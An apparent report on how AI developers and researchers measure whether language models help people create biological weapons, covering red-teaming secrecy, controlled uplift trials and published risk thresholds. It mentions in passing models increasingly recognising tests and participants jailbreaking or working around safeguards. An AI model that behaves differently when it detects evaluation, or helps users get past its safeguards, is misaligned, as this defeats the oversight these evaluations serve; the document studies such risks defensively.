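The instructions that testers receive also limit what they can find. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether an unsafeguarded variant would reveal sensitive, non-public information about biological threats. They were told to use short, open-ended prompts, to imitate the early steps of a person without specialised knowledge. According to the system card, which Turner quotes, the experts judged the model weak at this and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The result is reassuring about that kind of user, but it is much weaker evidence about a specialist who supplies detailed ideas and asks the model to develop them. Two people also cannot represent the whole range of specialists. As with benchmarks, the model's growing tendency to recognise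 tests makes the result less certain.

### Secrecy and independence

Most of what red-teamers find stays private, because describing a dangerous answer in enough detail to convince readers would reveal the answer itself. OpenAI ran the exercise with the pandemic experts in a secure setting, kept the details within the testing group and published only the overall verdict. Anthropic briefed governments and other laboratories on its 2023 results but withheld the specifics from the public. The public edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) is also redacted. Developers also withhold details of their safeguards that could help people get around them.

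When developers keep the details of red-teaming secret, readers cannot check whether the experts asked good questions or whether the verdict follows from the answers. Concern about hazardous content does not explain every omission, because reports also leave out details about benchmarks, which are easier to describe safely than a conversation about weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting such evaluations. For one widely used benchmark, OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any evaluation, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23.

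Independent evaluators try to make up for some of this with rules about money, control and disclosure. In its published principles, SecureBio says it accepts company funding to cover the costs of some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results. It discloses the funding, chooses its own methods and states which model versions it received. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but cannot have unfavourable findings removed. SecureBio also withholds hazardous information and says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

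SecureBio also tries to prevent developers from training models to pass its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on the rest. It reports only summary figures, so that a company cannot work on individual questions, and its contracts forbid training on any of its tests. These precautions matter in cases like GPT-6.2 Astra's, where the benchmark that exposed a fault was also used to check the repair.

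SecureBio helped write the industry standard that these principles build on, so it is partly complying with its own rules. It also depends on developers for access, and when the arrangement is voluntary, the developer decides which evaluators to admit and for how long. SecureBio has a public contract from CAISI to develop biological evaluations, and it belongs to a consortium that will supply them to the European Commission over three years. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers of the most capable models to use external evaluators and disclose the results.

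## Trials with written plans and computer tasks

An expert who reads a model's answers can only estimate how much they would help someone else. Researchers measure the help directly by running controlled trials. They assign some people to use a language model and others to use only the internet, give both groups the same task and compare the scores. The trials in this section involve no laboratory work, and all end in a document or computer file, such as a plan, a protocol or a set of answers.

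Random assignment keeps the two groups similar in skill on average. Some researchers instead give each person several tasks, some with the model and some without it, and compare that person's results across the two conditions. Ideally the graders don't know who had the model, because knowing could influence their marks.

Questions with an answer key can be scored by counting correct answers, but open-ended work needs expert graders, who usually score it for one or more of accuracy, completeness and viability. Accuracy is whether the essential steps are present and correct. Completeness is whether the answer includes the details someone would need to carry out those steps, and viability is whether the plan as a whole could work. A long, detailed plan can score well for completeness and still contain an error that makes it unworkable.

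### The studies of 2024

RAND ran one of the first of these trials, described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. For each of four fictional scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

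Four experts judged each plan's biological feasibility and four judged its operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, discussed their disagreements in person and then gave final scores. RAND combined the average biological score *B* and the average operational score *O* into a viability score, √(*B* × *O*), which is lower than an ordinary average when the two scores differ. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was 2.37 rather than 2.88.

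Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the level that RAND called satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help plan such an attack.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. The published scores imply a 95% interval for the models' effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The upper end would be a gain of nearly a quarter over the internet-only average, while the lower end would mean that the models lowered scores.

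The people on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, came first with a score of 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, it succeeded by reading the scientific literature carefully, and jailbreaking contributed little. Its score is hard to compare with the rest because only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

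Refusals are another possible reason for the null result. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers. The trial therefore measured what teams could get from models with safeguards, which may have been less than the same models could have provided without them.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants worked individually on five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Graders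 who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. Participants with the model were no faster, and their answers were no more original. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

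The correction matters because someone who makes enough comparisons will find a "significant" one by luck. OpenAI used the Bonferroni method, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups allow 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, only a very large effect can reach that level. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected mainly to this correction. OpenAI noted that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

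The experts' larger gains don't show that experts benefit more from a model. They had a research version of GPT-4 that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The gain in completeness may also be partly an artefact of how the answers were written, since a model writes down everything relevant and a person who finds the same facts online may leave some out.

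The scoring could also hide differences. A participant who missed an early step received no credit for later ones, because those steps would then fail. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's 2025 trials removed one of these difficulties by giving some participants a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes the trials in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic recruited through two contracting firms. They had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the comparison because the internet is the most accessible alternative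 to a model. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

In the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants with the model did somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The uplift in these trials was one reason Anthropic applied stricter protections to that model.

Groups this small can detect only large effects. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With ten people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends almost 19 points in either direction. A measured gain of 30 points could then reflect a true gain between 11 and 49 points.

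Few companies had published anything comparable. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for the six other developers it assessed. These included OpenAI, so the institute evidently did not count the GPT-4 study.

### Novices on eight sets of tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains for people without biological training. The data company Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers. Novices worked on computer-based ("in silico") questions and projects from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Earlier trials had tested one model at a time, but these participants could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers.

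In the study, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the long coding and design tasks. Each person in this second group worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

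Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The gains varied widely, as these average scores show.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Overall, novices with models in Zhang and colleagues' study were right roughly three and a half times as often as the control group. Their adjusted accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without models, a gain of about 12 percentage points. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, so an accuracy of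 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is close to the adjusted figure.

The control group's 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test is close to the score expected from random guessing, partly because SecureBio filtered out questions a web search could answer. The result is still good evidence that models supply answers a novice can't find by searching, but the ratio between the groups' scores would be smaller on questions chosen without that filter.

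The exception, Long-Form Virology, supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based, so participants only had to interpret it, and the two groups performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper left little for a model to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and models refused some requests, so the result is less reliable than the others.

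Expert scores were available for four benchmarks, and novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% compared with 25.3% for the novices. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

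Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' result. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of that benchmark's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

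The likely explanation is that novices sometimes rejected correct answers. Most of them tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A benchmark score for the model alone can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with it, even when the task is only to answer questions.

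### Biologists writing a protocol

Trained biologists can better judge a model's suggestions. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They had 16 working hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that is already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

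Six biologists used only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own as an agent, for a total of 33 protocols, 28 of them written by the biologists.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 |
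| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. In the earlier trial, biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, according to that model's system card. But the group with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one less day or because groups of ten vary by chance. As in the novice study, the model alone did about as well as the people using it.

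No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with access to Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The card describes no control group for this exercise.

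In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams instead of individuals. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. In an early version of the crop-protection exercise, two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included a plant-disease specialist. With so few teams, this is weak evidence that specialists had lost their advantage. If expertise made no difference, general biologists would take the top two places one time in five, and specialists did slightly better when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1.

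Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but this is a guess by people who had seen the finished work.

Anthropic now relies heavily on exercises like these in its decisions. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the company's conclusion about novel weapons depends mostly on the weak judgement and ideas models showed when working with people.

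### Why the later results are larger

The models improved greatly between the trials. RAND's teams used models from summer 2023, and OpenAI's participants used GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools. The novices in the 2026 study had models that could reason at length, and one that could search the internet and write research reports. Anthropic's biologists had an even newer model, with search and research tools.

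Safeguards explain only some of the difference. They hindered participants in RAND's study and OpenAI's students, and Anthropic removed them for its own trials. But the novices in the 2026 study gained a lot from models with safeguards, and nearly 90% of those with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Their tasks were mostly questions about laboratory methods, which look much less suspicious than a request to plan an attack, so this figure is weak evidence of how the same safeguards would have handled RAND's scenarios.

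The tasks also changed. RAND scored whole plans, in which good biology could not make up for poor logistics. OpenAI found that a quick search would turn up much of the information its tasks required, which left little for GPT-4 to add. In the 2026 study, many of the questions could not be answered by searching. A model of the same ability would probably have shown more uplift on those questions than on either of the 2024 tasks.

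No trial changed only one of these factors, so it is unknown how much of the increase comes from better models. Anthropic's protocol trial comes closest because it used similar tasks for three successive models, and the trend across those models was uneven.

### From a better document to a working result

A protocol works only if every essential step is right, so a higher average score may add very little to the chance of success. Suppose the 18 critical failures in Anthropic's rubric are equally likely and independent. With an average of 6.6 failures, each step has a 63% chance of being right, and the chance that all 18 are right is 0.63¹⁸, or about 0.03%. Reducing the average by a third, to 4.3, raises that chance to only about 0.7%. Reducing it to one failure would raise the chance to about 36%. Progress in written trials can therefore make little practical difference for a long time and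 then make a large difference quite suddenly.

People also find it hard to tell which of their answers are wrong. In the 2026 novice study, when participants with access to models said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Equally confident controls were right about 35% of the time, so the models improved people's judgement of their own answers.

Someone with a perfect written protocol may still be unable to carry it out. Anthropic stresses that the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts and requires tacit knowledge that a score on a written plan largely does not measure. OpenAI reached a similar view after finding that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Bioterrorism has nevertheless remained rare, which suggests that laboratory access and practical expertise are more likely obstacles than information.

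Written trials could also understate the help a model gives. Graders mark a finished document, including its errors, but someone working in a laboratory may notice that a step has failed, describe the result to the model and try again. Laboratory trials can test whether novices are able to use a model this way.

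## Trials in a real laboratory

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models did much better on computer tasks than novices without them, but nobody had to keep cells alive or measure out a liquid. Testing whether the gains carry over to physical work is slow and expensive, and there has been only one large public trial.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people worked alone on laboratory tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half had a background in biological subjects, so many had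 studied some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models. Everyone had taken a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment. The model group could choose among the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their deployment classifiers switched off, and switch to new ones as they came out. The internet group's computers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

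The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which served as a proxy for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used low-risk materials and a harmless virus, and nobody carried the product of one task into the next. Participants had an objective for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need. They had no protocols and were trained only in safety and in using language models, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

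Active Site registered its main outcome in advance and mixed the samples from the two groups before testing them, so the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. After the laboratory work ended, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. It made this change before learning which group anyone was in. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models under test, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that funders advised on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it.

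### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken alone, this result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because the ratio depends on only nine people. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, which would have suggested a small benefit. The successes also clustered in the same few people. In the internet group, about 12% passed virus production and 18% passed cloning. If the two results had been unrelated, only one or two people would have passed both, but at least five did. Individual ability or persistence apparently mattered a lot, so a few unusually capable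 people who happened to be in one group could have decided the main result.

Active Site had planned for many more successes. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would then have had 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The tasks proved much harder than expected. Using the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. From a baseline of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rise to about 12%, which the trial would have missed almost two times in three. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to detect that rise with 90% power.

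The trial is more informative about large effects, especially in absolute terms. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the published counts by one common method, is from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. This excludes the gain of more than 20 points that Active Site designed the trial to detect.

Most specialists had also expected a larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were the least accurate, with 30% and 40%. That virologists overestimated the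 success rate without models suggests that specialists underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner, though 17 people is a small sample.

### Gains on single tasks and steps

People with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
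| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference was clearest in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap in success rates this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a gap that chance would produce 2.5% of the time.

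That last figure would normally count as significant, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each one measures a distinct skill. The Bonferroni method, which OpenAI used in its GPT-4 study, would lower the threshold to 1.25% for four tasks, and the cell culture result would not meet it. Restricting the analysis to people who attended regularly can also undo the balance that random assignment creates. That risk seems small here because the groups lost almost the same number of people (13 with models and 12 without).

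Many participants made progress on a task without finishing it, which a count of passes doesn't include. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead on 21 steps, all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead on several steps. A statistical model that allows for this gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further.

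After seeing the results, the team also devised an analysis that combined all five tasks. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes inform the estimates for those with few. The team estimated that models multiply a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the other tasks pulled the estimate up to 1.32. These estimates are less reliable if models help with different tasks in different ways, as the participants' chat records suggest they do.

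### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study had the opposite problem because its task turned out to be too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over about three days, each tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, with a second attempt if the first failed.

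On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five who had the internet but not the model. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After two attempts, four people in the model group and three in the internet group had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the model group and two in the internet group.

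Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden some of the model's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task separated the groups poorly, because most people could complete it without AI. The pilot and the Active Site trial both show that it is difficult to pick a suitable task, because researchers can't easily predict how novices will do, and a difference between groups is hard to detect if nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds.

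The pilot's main contribution is its observations of people at work. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. The o1 model did not seem to invent buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

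Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should abandon formal hypothesis tests. They say that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed record of where a model helps or misleads is more useful than a verdict on whether uplift occurred. Such records proved valuable in the Active Site trial. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how large the effect is, and descriptions alone can't provide that. The difference in the pilot was one person after two attempts, which is compatible with almost any effect.

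### Why high scores did not carry over

The models in the Active Site trial were already very good at written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors. The trial's chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks help explain why this ability made so little difference.

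Wrong advice from the models was one cause. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they also had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and they often made mistakes. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate.

SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the records and found that this problem was larger than the original analysis had suggested. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined a part of the cloning task that participants could do entirely at a computer, choosing the right materials and method. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the trial had recorded 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to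 their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did.

The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41% among people who had planned correctly, compared with the 21% that the original figures implied. If all 60 had planned correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, roughly 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because people who spot a model's mistakes may also be better at the hands-on work. The counts cover only the model group, so they show how the models failed to help but not whether people did worse with them than with the internet.

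Users' skill with the models was another limit. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image (excluding Claude users, whose records did not include uploaded files), although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices often couldn't recognise a wrong or incomplete answer and didn't know what to ask next, whereas benchmark questions come from experts who supply the relevant details in the correct terms. More practice within the trial did not obviously help, since heavy users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

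Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares training in biology to learning plumbing or surgery, where a beginner fails repeatedly while someone experienced watches. A video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how to hold an instrument.

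The results for the separate tasks fit this account less well. Active Site had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because it relies heavily on clean technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. More than four in five people in both groups failed at cloning, which includes a good deal of desk work. Missing hand skills were still a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who had planned the cloning correctly failed anyway. But the trial gives little support to the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier, equally strong for all laboratory work. Some failures that looked like a lack of skill came from bad advice, which a better model can correct.

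### What the result means for late-2026 models

The trial measured models from the summer of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the chat records. They also found that the older models performed much worse than newer ones on poorly worded prompts, the kind a novice writes. Both changes should increase uplift in tasks like cloning, so the null result of 2025 isn't an upper limit on what a novice could do with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1.

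The newer models' higher benchmark scores also do not show that uplift is large. Scores above the expert level did not predict success in the laboratory in 2025, and higher scores do not improve a novice's manual skills. After seeing the results, forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The same forecasters had overestimated the effect in 2025, so they may have overcorrected.

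Evidence from the UK's AISI points to a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public survey of its test results. According to Transformer, models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did, and AISI tested this in a working laboratory. That figure covers only writing the protocol, not carrying it out. AISI's internal studies also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at helping to troubleshoot experiments. The novices' success can't count as uplift without a comparison group, since five people in Active Site's internet group also succeeded at a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues class AISI's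 laboratory work among earlier studies that were small, short or both.

No public controlled trial appears to have tested experienced biologists at the bench with and without a model. This is a large gap if experts are the more dangerous users, as some biosecurity researchers argue. The nearest evidence is about ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work. That report was not a trial, and scientists who already know their techniques may need a different kind of help from someone trying an unfamiliar one.

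The trial remains useful as a baseline. Before it, experts disagreed widely about what an untrained person could do in eight weeks with a good laboratory and the internet. About one in fifteen participants completed the core tasks. Active Site made this easier by providing the equipment and materials, simplifying some of the work and never asking anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process, so the figure is not an estimate of how many novices could build a virus. But participants also worked under limits that someone with a serious purpose would not accept. They could work for only four hours a day, could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and had to stop after eight weeks.

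### Using such trials to make decisions

Righetti believes the trial should have happened earlier, and mainly blames a shortage of people who can run one. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench but more than the $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. It took four people's full attention for over a year, but much of that work was new and would be quicker next time. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place.

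Timing is harder to solve because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended. Righetti therefore suggests running trials separately from releases, about twice a year, and using them to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict anything about the real world. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model that is already in use. This works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can reverse the release, which rules out open-weight models.

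Righetti also warns against treating a trial's result as conclusive, because it may underestimate the model's eventual effect. A trial measures a model's ability together with the participants' skill in using it, and both can improve after the trial ends, as people gain experience and other companies build tools around the model. Trials of expert teams working on new threats will be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer supervision. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting these trials now.

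The trial also changed expert opinion less than its surprising result might suggest. Of the 65 forecasters who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. Righetti advises developers to have safeguards ready before any trial produces a result like that, because classifiers take months to build and need testing in real use. A company that waited for proof of danger would have to build its safeguards while the dangerous model was already available, or delay the model until they were finished.

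## How much uplift counts as meaningful

A trial can measure how much a model helps people with a task, but the developer still has to decide how much help is too much. The largest developers publish thresholds that describe what a model would have to enable before the company applies stronger safeguards.

### The thresholds in force

The current wording of Anthropic's two thresholds is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. CB-1 concerns known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones. OpenAI defined its High and Critical levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind set its level, "CBRN uplift 1", in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

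| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need |
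| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole production cycle without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

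The baselines also differ. The baseline for CB-2 is the best AI models of 2023, while the baseline for OpenAI's High threshold is the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots existed. Help that people could already get from a chatbot in 2023 therefore counts towards High but not towards CB-2. The definition of CB-1 doesn't include a year.

None of these definitions gives a number for uplift. Anthropic's CB-1 relies on the word "significantly", and OpenAI's High relies on "meaningful". The closest to a quantity is Anthropic's note that a novel weapon counts if its consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

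Each threshold also triggers different actions. At CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep or improve the protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. At CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least that strong to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and send recommendations to policymakers. It also recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard at CB-2, strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to this alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

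### Why no single ratio can serve

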